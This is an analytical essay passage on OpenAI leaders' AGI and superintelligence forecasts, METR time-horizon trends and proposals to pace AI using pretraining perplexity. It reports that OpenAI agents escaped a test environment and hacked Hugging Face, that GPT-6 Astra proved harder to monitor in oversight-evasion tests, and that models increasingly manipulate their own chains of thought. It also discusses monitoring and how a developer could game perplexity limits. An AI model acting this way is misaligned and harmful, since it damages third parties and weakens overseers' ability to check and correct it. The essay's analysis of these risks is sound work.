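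The success rates allow a rough projection. Fitting METR's curve to the March figures gives a task length of about 50 minutes at which unaided agents succeed half the time. With the October figures, it is about 2 hours and 13 minutes, which implies a doubling every five months. Seventeen more months at that rate would bring it to about 23 hours, or three working days, in March 2028. A system like that would be an excellent intern, but it would rarely finish a project of several months alone.

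The target therefore seems to need faster progress than OpenAI's own data show. If the length doubled every two and a half months instead, it would reach about six working weeks by the deadline. AI could cause that faster doubling by speeding up AI research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Both extrapolations are too sensitive to a few numbers to rule the target in or out.

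The most convincing evidence of success would be a much larger version of the shadow evaluations. Researchers could give a system dozens of unpublished questions, with several weeks for each. Graders who didn't know which papers came from machines would have to accept the system's work about as often as that of good human teams. On Epoch's test, the system should find a method that, with equal training time, performs as well as a human one it had never seen, and it should report the result honestly.

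OpenAI's own evidence should also include projects that last weeks in which people rarely have to intervene, and specific improvements in a flagship model that agents proposed, tested and completed. Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks would help here, because each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Progress on deciding and designing would be much stronger evidence than further progress on coding.

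OpenAI will have missed its March 2028 goal if people still choose the research questions and rescue most long projects then, even if agents do a hundred days of work for every day a human works. It might also miss the date because it chooses to slow down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it has promised to slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. A longer pause in 2027 could make the company miss its target even if its methods were good enough to reach it.

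## What OpenAI's chief scientists and research heads expected, 2019 to 2026

There is little sign that Altman gave earlier dates for AGI than the people who run OpenAI's research, though one might expect him to because he has to raise money for the company. The research heads rarely gave dates while they worked there, but the few they gave were close to his. Sutskever gave the longest timeline, eighteen months after he left.

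### Sutskever at OpenAI: prediction as understanding

Sutskever said in 2019 that no one knew how long AGI would take, and he mostly maintained that position as chief scientist. In May 2020 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level intelligence would require deep learning and perhaps another small idea. He said more about timing on 27 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, asked him how long other businesses had before AGI could do everything they did.

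In the transcript *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever replied, "I hesitate to give you a number". He thought that optimistic people who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. He compared language models to a self-driving Tesla, which looked as if it could do everything but was still far from reliable. He expected AI to become more and more valuable for several years before AGI. When Patel asked what share of the economy AI would make up by 2030, Sutskever said his error bars were "in log scale" and that he could imagine a huge percentage or a disappointingly small one.

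Two months later he co-signed the statement that expert-level systems were "conceivable" within ten years, and in July he co-signed the one that superintelligence "could" arrive this decade. His error bars were wide enough that he could have signed both without changing his mind.

Sutskever was more definite about why OpenAI's method might take AI beyond human ability. Patel raised the common objection that a model trained to predict what people write can only learn to copy them. Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. He argued that what people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a very good predictor has to work out what those are. One could then ask it what a person with far more insight than anyone alive would do, and it could extrapolate from the people it had learned about.

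He had discussed the link between prediction and understanding since at least October 2022, when he appeared on Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). In his best-known example, which he gave at an Nvidia event in March 2023, a detective novel stops just before the detective names the culprit, and a model that can predict the name must have followed the plot.

If Sutskever was right, OpenAI could get past human level by scaling up the method it already had; otherwise, progress would slow near human level until somebody found another method. The detective novel makes the first half of his argument plausible, but tokens like the culprit's name are rare. If one token in a thousand takes real insight to predict, and a model learns to give those tokens a probability of 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent, its average loss falls by only 0.004. That is 0.2 per cent of the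 1.88 loss that the 2020 scaling law gives for a thousand petaflop/s-days, and a laboratory could get the same improvement from about 4 per cent more compute. A model can therefore get much better at prediction over a long time without learning to work out who the culprit is. The step from ordinary people to an imaginary genius is weaker still, because there is no text to check the extrapolation against. Sutskever himself thought it would work only "to a pretty decent degree".

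He told Patel that prediction, the existing paradigm, would go very far but was quite likely not AGI's final form, and that the next paradigm would probably combine older ideas. He said that text would eventually run out. He thought models were good at multi-step reasoning when they could think out loud, and expected special training to make them much better. Eighteen months later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained that way. His forecast was good, but he was well placed to make it, since OpenAI got its first convincing results from such training within months of the interview.

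### Three research leaders in 2024

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, gave the clearest date. In May 2024 Patel asked him for his median estimate of when AI would replace him in his own job, and he said maybe five years, or about May 2029. An AI that could do Schulman's job would be close to the automated researcher that OpenAI later aimed to build by March 2028, about a year before his estimate. In January 2025 Altman forecast that AGI would probably arrive before Donald Trump left office, a deadline only a few months earlier than Schulman's estimate.

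Schulman was optimistic because he expected models to handle longer tasks. He predicted, roughly correctly, that within a year or two they would carry out whole coding projects instead of suggesting how to write a single function, partly because companies would train them on longer tasks. He also thought that if AGI came much sooner than expected, developers might have to slow down training and agree on limits.

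Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told an audience at Dartmouth College in June 2024 to expect PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks in the next couple of years. When her interviewer pressed her, she said a year and a half, or about December 2025. Three months later, OpenAI reported that o1 had beaten people with PhDs on a set of science questions. Her forecast came true early, but it was easy to meet because it covered only "specific tasks", and it implied little about AGI.

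Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, gave no date. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, he told The Verge that the company had spent many months on reasoning because it was "the critical breakthrough". By the end of that month, McGrew, Murati and Schulman had all announced they were leaving. Schulman joined Anthropic and Murati founded her own AI company, so their departures are not good evidence that they had stopped expecting AGI soon.

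### What Sutskever said after he left

Sutskever made his later statements as a competitor of OpenAI. He co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, and by late 2025 it had raised $3 billion, far less than OpenAI. With less money, SSI benefits if investors believe that ideas matter more than scale.

In December 2024 Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". Estimates of the supply of text support his argument. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, a laboratory that uses 100 times as much compute needs ten times as much text. Meta trained its largest language model of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that year that people had published roughly 300 trillion usable tokens, though with a wide margin of error. That is 20 times as much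 text, enough for 400 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, a laboratory reaches that limit in a little over four years, around the end of 2028.

Sutskever mentioned agents, synthetic data and longer thinking as possible successors to pretraining. He expected future systems to reason properly but declined to say when. Some people wrongly took the talk to mean that pretraining was finished. Sutskever had said only that it would end in its existing form, which is consistent with Pachocki's report in 2026 that better pretraining was making models "much smarter" even when they wrote out no reasoning.

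Patel interviewed Sutskever again on 25 November 2025 and asked when a system would be able to learn as well as a person and then become superhuman. This time Sutskever gave a range, "I think like 5 to 20" years, or between late 2030 and late 2045. In July 2023 he had written that superintelligence could arrive this decade, and his new range began as the decade ended. He had probably become less optimistic, though his 2023 statement didn't rule out 2045.

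He thought the term "AGI" had misled people, because by its standard a human being isn't an AGI. A person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and learns on the job instead. The superintelligence he had in mind would start out like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little, then go off to learn programming or medicine.

He argued that existing models fall short of this because they generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thought AI models resembled the first. When companies choose tasks for reinforcement learning, they often take inspiration from the tests they want their models to pass, so test scores rise faster than usefulness.

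A teenager, by contrast, learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt. Evolution might explain this for driving, since our ancestors needed to see and move well for millions of years. It can't easily explain why people learn mathematics and programming from few examples, because nobody needed those skills until recently. Sutskever concluded that people probably have a better general method of learning, and that somebody can find it. He said he had opinions about what it was but couldn't discuss them.

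He therefore divided the history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research. He didn't believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything, and he expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". According to The Decoder, he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

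His diagnosis is more convincing than his dates. He gave no calculation for either 5 or 20 years, and probably couldn't have, since nobody can predict when an unknown principle will be discovered. He kept his own ideas about it secret, so outsiders can't judge how close he is. He also complained that a model asked to fix a bug sometimes introduces a second one and then brings back the first, but this became less typical as models improved in 2026. Still, agents on two research projects that year did all the engineering and then chose poor experiments, much as his over-trained student might have.

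Commercial interest doesn't fully explain his view either. While he still worked at OpenAI, he told Musk in 2017 that several key ideas were missing, and told Patel in March 2023 that the paradigm would probably change.

### Pachocki and how long models can work

Jakub Pachocki, who took over from Sutskever in May 2024, thinks OpenAI already has most of what it needs. He told Nature in May 2025 that his idea of AGI had kept changing. As a student he had thought mastering Go was a distant milestone, but AlphaGo did it in 2016. He said AI that had a real economic effect and did research on its own was now "closest to what I previously emotionally thought of as AGI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence*. He expected substantial progress on autonomous research by the end of the decade. In October 2025, he and Altman set March 2028 as the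 target for an automated researcher.

Pachocki often measures progress by how long a model can work without help. In the Nature interview, he said that Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, could work unsupervised for "10 or 20 minutes" and produce something useful, according to Briefly's *'AI models are capable of novel research'*. That September, in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, Pachocki, Chen and colleagues (2025) discussed a more ambitious goal, an automated researcher that could generate new ideas. On the podcast Core Memory in December, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said he expected the first stage within a year: people would still come up with the ideas, but models would implement and debug them.

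By March 2026 Pachocki thought OpenAI was close to having models "capable of working indefinitely in a coherent way just like people do". *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) also quotes his prediction of "a whole research lab in a data center", with people still setting the goals. In April he said on another podcast that OpenAI was not very far from models that could work alone for a couple of days (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). The period he had described eleven months earlier was a quarter of an hour.

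Running time is a weak measure unless the work stays coherent, because a program stuck in a loop can also run indefinitely. Some agents might run for days, but in the figures OpenAI published in September 2026, people had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Doug Downey, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Heaven that coding agents were "incredibly useful", but treated their use in broader areas of science as an open question.

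In the April podcast, Pachocki gave a technical reason to expect models to handle longer tasks. He argued that long tasks pose much the same difficulty as scoring results in fields such as law and medicine. Even if a mathematics problem has a definite answer, someone who will spend a year on it has no clear way to judge what to do on the first day. A model that learns to evaluate partial progress should therefore get better at both long tasks and vague ones. He thought models would improve at this somewhat even without more reinforcement learning, because better pretraining gives them an idea of what good half-finished work looks like.

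The argument is sensible. If it is right, progress could spread beyond mathematics and programming quite suddenly, but a single unsolved problem could also hold back both. Pachocki said there were "very encouraging signs" in these more general fields but gave no results. He did not expect a system in 2026 that people could simply tell to improve a model's abilities or solve alignment. He said of the intern, "we have the pieces; we mostly just need to put them together".

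### Is an idea missing?

Pachocki and Sutskever disagree most clearly about continual learning, which Altman had said GPT-5 lacked. By early 2026, several start-ups were working on it because they thought the big laboratories had neglected it. Pachocki said this confused him. He agreed that continual learning was the goal but thought GPT models already had a form of it, called in-context learning. A model shown a few examples of a new task can often do it without any change to its parameters. Pachocki said OpenAI had scaled up its models partly to strengthen this ability, and that reinforcement learning helped the models use it more efficiently.

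It is unclear whether a model can learn a profession in this way or only pick up a format. A surgeon gains more from five years of work than a collection of notes. But GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, achieved with software that preserved its earlier reasoning, favours Pachocki's view because it shows how much a model can gain from a record of its own experience. The puzzles are small, self-contained worlds, so the result doesn't show whether a model could learn a profession. A better test would give a model a textbook and some months of practice in a field absent from its training data, then compare its progress with a student's. OpenAI's dates are reasonable if models keep catching up on tests like that as they grow, but Sutskever's range is a better guide if they level off.

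### "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki set out his expectations in his essay *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026 and traced them to a research project called RLSlow. In mid-2023 the project produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which are pretrained models that learn to form their own chains of thought. He and a colleague, Szymon Sidor, spent that night at the office, wondering how to alert people to what was coming. OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until more than a year later, so its researchers had a reason for short timelines that outsiders couldn't see.

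Pachocki was now more specific than "in our lifetime". He wrote that internal results had given him "a strong expectation" that AI could keep advancing this fast until it reached recursive self-improvement. If development continued on its current path, he wrote, the systems of the next few years would probably bring jumps at least as large as those of the previous three years, and would increasingly drive their own development.

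METR's measure gives a rough idea of how large such a jump would be, though Pachocki didn't use it. GPT-4, the best model of mid-2023, had a time horizon of about five and a half minutes. By May 2026 the best models had reached about 16 hours, the most that METR could reliably measure. That is about a 175-fold increase, and another of the same size would bring the horizon to about 2,800 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. A system like that would probably count as an automated researcher if it also succeeded at messy, open-ended projects.

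Pachocki's forecast is hedged, since he strongly expects only that progress "could" continue. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the internal results. But he was arguing for slower development, and a scientist who only wanted to attract investors would be unlikely to add that no one was prepared for the consequences.

His main reason was still compute. He wrote that OpenAI had learned around 2017, from several projects, that larger experiments consistently gave better results. He saw the new algorithms since then largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", because laboratories with more compute tend to make more of them. Sutskever had used history to argue the opposite. AlexNet needed only two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. The two views are partly compatible, because a good idea may take little compute to test, but a laboratory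 with more compute can test more ideas and is more likely to find it.

Pachocki also argued that AI doesn't have to match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous. "It just needs to surpass enough of them", he wrote. Forecasts of when AI will match the last human ability may therefore focus on the wrong date. If AI does the parts of a research project that used to take 80 per cent of the time, and does them ten times as fast, the project takes 28 per cent as long, even if the AI is useless at everything else. But the project can never go more than five times as fast while people do the remaining fifth at their old speed. Self-improvement can therefore start well before AI matches people at everything, but the abilities AI still lacks could keep the process slow.

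He conceded that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. He wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research in particular, but had prioritized RSI and automated alignment research. Two days later, the company published its Navier–Stokes proof.

### A forecaster who wanted to slow down

Pachocki worried most that OpenAI was losing its best way of checking what its models had learned, which was to read their chains of thought. If training rewards only the results, a model has no direct incentive to write reasoning that hides bad intentions. He said this check was becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise. He added that models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

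He therefore expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped for and expected voluntary slowdowns until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

He had already signed an open letter in July asking the US government to help pace AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said about 1,337 people had signed it, from all the major Western labs, including Sutskever's SSI.

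The Next Web criticised the essay by comparing it with figures OpenAI had published the same day. On 7 August the company had moved Astra into more secure environments because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

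OpenAI took this as evidence of flexibility, since compute stays valuable under new controls and researchers find other uses for it. That is a fair answer if the aim was to contain one dangerous model, and some of the other work may have been on safety. But it answers the larger point poorly, because a slowdown that leaves a company's total compute almost unchanged may do little to delay RSI, especially if Pachocki is right that compute drives progress. Altman reposted the essay and called it important, but that didn't commit the company to using less compute.

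In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards RSI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but he acknowledged that greatly accelerating deep learning research was probably not what researchers should collectively do. His strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that people would need them for defence against other AI. Every leading laboratory can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will slow down. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for RSI at OpenAI, welcomed voluntary slowdowns but thought it hard to rely on every developer to make them. Pachocki's answer was international coordination. He promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling "as needed", but did not name a level of risk at which it would have to.

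His forecast applies only if development continues on its current path, and he was asking companies and governments to change that path. If they do, RSI could arrive years later than he expected without contradicting his forecast.

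## 2026: from AGI "by the end of the year" to proposed limits on superintelligence

Altman moved his predicted dates earlier during 2026, and by late August he expected AGI within about four months. By December he was asking for limits on how capable AI could become and how quickly it could advance. When AI reaches a given level of capability now depends partly on whether OpenAI and its competitors choose to limit or slow its development.

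### February to August: closer dates

In February Altman told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that OpenAI might be only a couple of years from early versions of true superintelligence. If so, he said, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. In his September 2024 essay he had written of a "few thousand days", which meant 2030 at the earliest, so his earliest date was now about two years sooner.

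He hedged both statements, and the one about data centres would be hard to check because intellectual capacity has no unit. If data centres held 100 million AI chips by then, each chip would have to match the intellectual capacity of eighty people, since the world has about eight billion. That isn't absurd, because one chip can serve many users at once, but somebody would have to decide whether handling eighty routine emails counts as much as eighty people at work. Data centres could also reach that total without any single system being smarter than a person.

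In April Brockman was more definite about how OpenAI would reach AGI, but not about when. OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, Sora, to concentrate on the GPT series, and in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked why. Brockman said OpenAI had "definitively answered" a debate about how far text models could go: "it is going to go to AGI". As an example, he described a physicist who gave OpenAI's model a problem he had been working on for some time and had a solution twelve hours later.

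One solved physics problem is good evidence that text models can do physics, but it doesn't settle whether they can do most other work. In the same interview, Brockman agreed that OpenAI might "absolutely" miss something by doubling down on text models, and he said that in this field "you have to make a bet", which wouldn't be necessary if the question had a definitive answer. He was explaining an unpopular product decision at the time, which may be why he sounded much surer than in 2018, when he told Congress it was unwise to be too confident in either direction.

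Altman's statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, gave no date for AGI or superintelligence. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". TechRadar found the language much softer than his 2025 claim that the takeoff had started. However, a company's principles are weak evidence of its timeline, and the softer tone lasted only three months.

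In an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity". He said he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and he expected it to be hugely positive. According to ABC News, the episode came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

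ABC News took "singularity" to mean the point at which AI can improve itself and progress becomes hard to control. Altman's claim was premature by that definition, because six weeks later OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

Altman gave his nearest date for AGI in an interview with Heath (2026) for *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, which Time published on 26 August. He expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. That was two years sooner than he had predicted in January 2025, when he thought AGI would probably arrive by January 2029. Early in 2026 he had said that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, but then explained that AGI would still take a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs. By August he must have thought that OpenAI had made most of them or soon would, unless he had lowered his standard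 for AGI.

Altman's forecast has an exact deadline, which is rare for him. But outsiders can't test an internal system, and since the forecast is about whether Altman himself would call it AGI, he could make the forecast come true by doing so.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman used the word first. At the briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after the Time interview appeared, he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. In May he had told the court in the Musk trial that the company was 80 per cent of the way there. When reporters asked whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI, he was less direct: "I think it might be about this model." Fried reported that Brockman left it to users to decide, then welcomed everyone to the AGI era.

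In the Stratechery interview recorded before the launch, he thought most people might consider AGI reached with the previous model, with Astra or with the next one. This fits what he said at the briefing if people have different thresholds and Astra had just crossed his. It also makes the announcement less important than it sounded, because a date that varies from person to person is more like an opinion about a product than an event. If AGI had already been 80 per cent complete in May, he must have thought the remaining 20 per cent took less than four months, but he didn't explain what it consisted of.

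OpenAI said that Astra could build a 3D model of a city and animate a car's transmission by operating ordinary design software. The model set new records on several tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, and it helped improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers. Its training run, on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas, was OpenAI's largest so far. Epoch AI had expected something like this a year earlier, when it argued that OpenAI could not keep improving its models through post-training alone.

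Astra's hacking ability may be better evidence of autonomy than any of the demonstrations. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", and a system that can do this meets that condition in at least one difficult field.

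The demonstrations are weaker evidence, partly because a company chooses what to demonstrate. One was a draft tax return based on a W-2, the form on which an American employer reports a worker's wages. A return that needs only a W-2 is about the simplest that anyone files, and ordinary software has prepared such returns for decades. Fried's main reservation was that nobody yet knew how well Astra would do such work in practice without serious mistakes.

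Another objection concerned supervision. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, told reporters that people need to be able to trust models more as the models do more on their own. Employers who can't check what a system is doing will let it do less alone, whatever its abilities. That limits how much of the economy's work they will hand over to Astra, though it doesn't show that Astra falls short of AGI.

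### What OpenAI's loss figures measure

In November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, the best way to follow AI's progress is to measure how well models predict after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

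The measure he proposed is perplexity. Its logarithm is the loss that Kaplan and colleagues had plotted in 2020:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)

perplexity = e<sup>log-perplexity</sup>

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 3.00, which average 1.77. The perplexity is e<sup>1.77</sup>, or about 5.9, roughly what it would be if the model had given equal probability to six words each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity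 of 0.

OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main log-perplexities, from which the other columns follow:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
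| A model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | about 2 | about 50% |

These small differences compound. Over 100 tokens, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 gives the code a programmer wrote about three million times the probability that GPT-4 gave it. Most of that gain may come from mundane details such as spacing and variable names, but a model that is slightly better at every token can still be much better at a whole program.

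AI had recently brought an avalanche of results in mathematics, and Pachocki also thought OpenAI "could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI's founders had used nearly the same hedge in May 2023, when they called expert-level AI "conceivable" within ten years. The wording commits him to very little, because he would not be wrong if no such advances came in 2027.

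The comparison with mathematics is reasonable up to a point. AI agents do best when a computer can score every attempt, and pretraining research can be scored by the loss a new method reaches with a given amount of compute. But a proof that passes the checker is finished, whereas a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only way to find out is to do a large training run. In 2026, Anthropic's automated researchers found an improvement on the weak-to-strong task that disappeared in a production model. A rapid increase in ideas that work at small scale therefore seems more likely than an equally rapid improvement in flagship models.

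### Seven times faster than what?

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexities of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Getting from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range in which OpenAI expects transformative abilities, would take more than three years at the old rate but only five and a half months at the new one.

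However, the older rate is a strange baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the graph is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that time, but nearly all of the improvement came from reasoning and other post-training. Ordinary progress in pretraining would look like a huge acceleration compared with that period.

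An anonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gw, thinks most of the break in METR's lines came from OpenAI releasing accumulated improvements together. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The break falls close to the arrival of a new base model, code-named Spud, in about March 2026. In April, Brockman told Kantrowitz that Spud contained "maybe two years worth of research". gw isn't certain that the pretraining fix explains the break, but considers it the best explanation so far.

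It is a good explanation. Altman's admission in August that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining supports it, and so does the arithmetic. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from September 2026, the loss fell by 0.23 in the 46 months after GPT-3.5's public release in ChatGPT, or about 0.06 a year. If the recent gains are largely a backlog, that average is a fairer baseline, and the new rate is about two and a half times as fast rather than seven. The rate should then slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. But if AI is already producing many of the new ideas in pretraining, as some of OpenAI's researchers suggested in November, the rate could stay high or rise. A few more models should show which explanation is better.

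The measurements may also distort the trend. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures don't correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which began with GPT-4o. If tokens become 5 per cent longer, a model that predicts a text equally well has a 5 per cent higher loss per token, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. At GPT-4's level that would add about 0.045 to the loss, equal to two years of progress at the old rate. This could hide real improvement in 2024 and 2025 and make the later fall look steeper. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that it's possible, since OpenAI used little test data.

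Other measures don't show the same break. METR suggested a reason on 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. Models differ in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer, and perplexity doesn't measure that gain. Two indices of overall ability do include it, and neither departs from its trend. If METR's hypothesis is right, reasoning kept ability rising while pretraining stalled, and pretraining now accounts for part of the rise again. Overall progress could then have been much steadier than the loss figures suggest.

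### Why a lower loss doesn't give a date

Pretraining loss alone would not have predicted the improvement from GPT-4o to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The two models had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of overall capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

In his December interview with the investment firm a16z, Altman described swarms of agents working on one problem as a new dimension of scaling, according to 凤凰网's Chinese translation, *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026). About ten thousand agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Ten thousand copies of a model may together do what one copy could not, even though their loss is the same.

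Even with training methods and the number of agents held fixed, nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, wrote of OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" where the abilities would fall on it. Pachocki could link a loss of 0.76 to mathematics because that had already happened. For the range around 0.69, he promised only "further transformative capabilities", which could mean an automated researcher or something much narrower.

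The loss also has a floor, because even a perfect model couldn't predict some things in code, such as the name a programmer chose for a file. Nobody knows where the floor is. If it is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 closes 44 per cent of the gap to the floor, and progress by this measure must soon slow down. If it is 0.30, the same fall closes 15 per cent. A slowdown near the floor wouldn't necessarily mean that AI had stopped improving, since the last predictable tokens may be the ones that take real insight.

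Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That would separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets, so a forecaster could estimate how far the trend would continue if spending stopped growing. Without such a graph, the loss figures are useful mainly for showing that pretraining still improves models, even though Sutskever's talk in December 2024 had led many people to expect the gains to stop.

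### Limits without numbers

Pachocki published the figures because he wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He admitted that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still thought it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

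Their reason was that "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI", something vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control (quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If a perfectly loyal system recommended a treaty for reasons no person could follow, for example, governments could still refuse to sign, but they couldn't judge whether refusing was wise. They would probably come to sign whatever it recommended. In 2023 OpenAI had given itself four years to solve alignment, but by this later argument, solving it would not have been enough.

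They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Read literally, this is the first time OpenAI's leaders publicly accepted that the company might never build superintelligence. They gave up less than this suggests, because OpenAI itself decides whether a given way of building superintelligence surrenders control.

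Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman didn't propose where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it or what would happen to those that didn't. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure and called it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But an IQ score compares people with one another, and nobody has given perplexity a human scale. People can't easily state a probability for every next token, and language models have long been better than people at guessing it. A limit relative to human ability therefore needs another measure as well.

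The proposal got a mixed but friendly reception. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, answered by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. If developers can't improve pretraining, they have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train.

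Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), three forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, thought a limit on pre-training perplexity was worth having but weaker than the alternatives. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, they pointed out that a developer could cheat. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity is infinite, so it would pass any limit while remaining extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

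A more serious worry is that existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Larsen and colleagues find this plausible, and think such a researcher could most likely build smarter systems despite the limit. If they are right, a limit on perplexity wouldn't delay recursive self-improvement much, and OpenAI would need to limit what its systems do as well as how well they predict.

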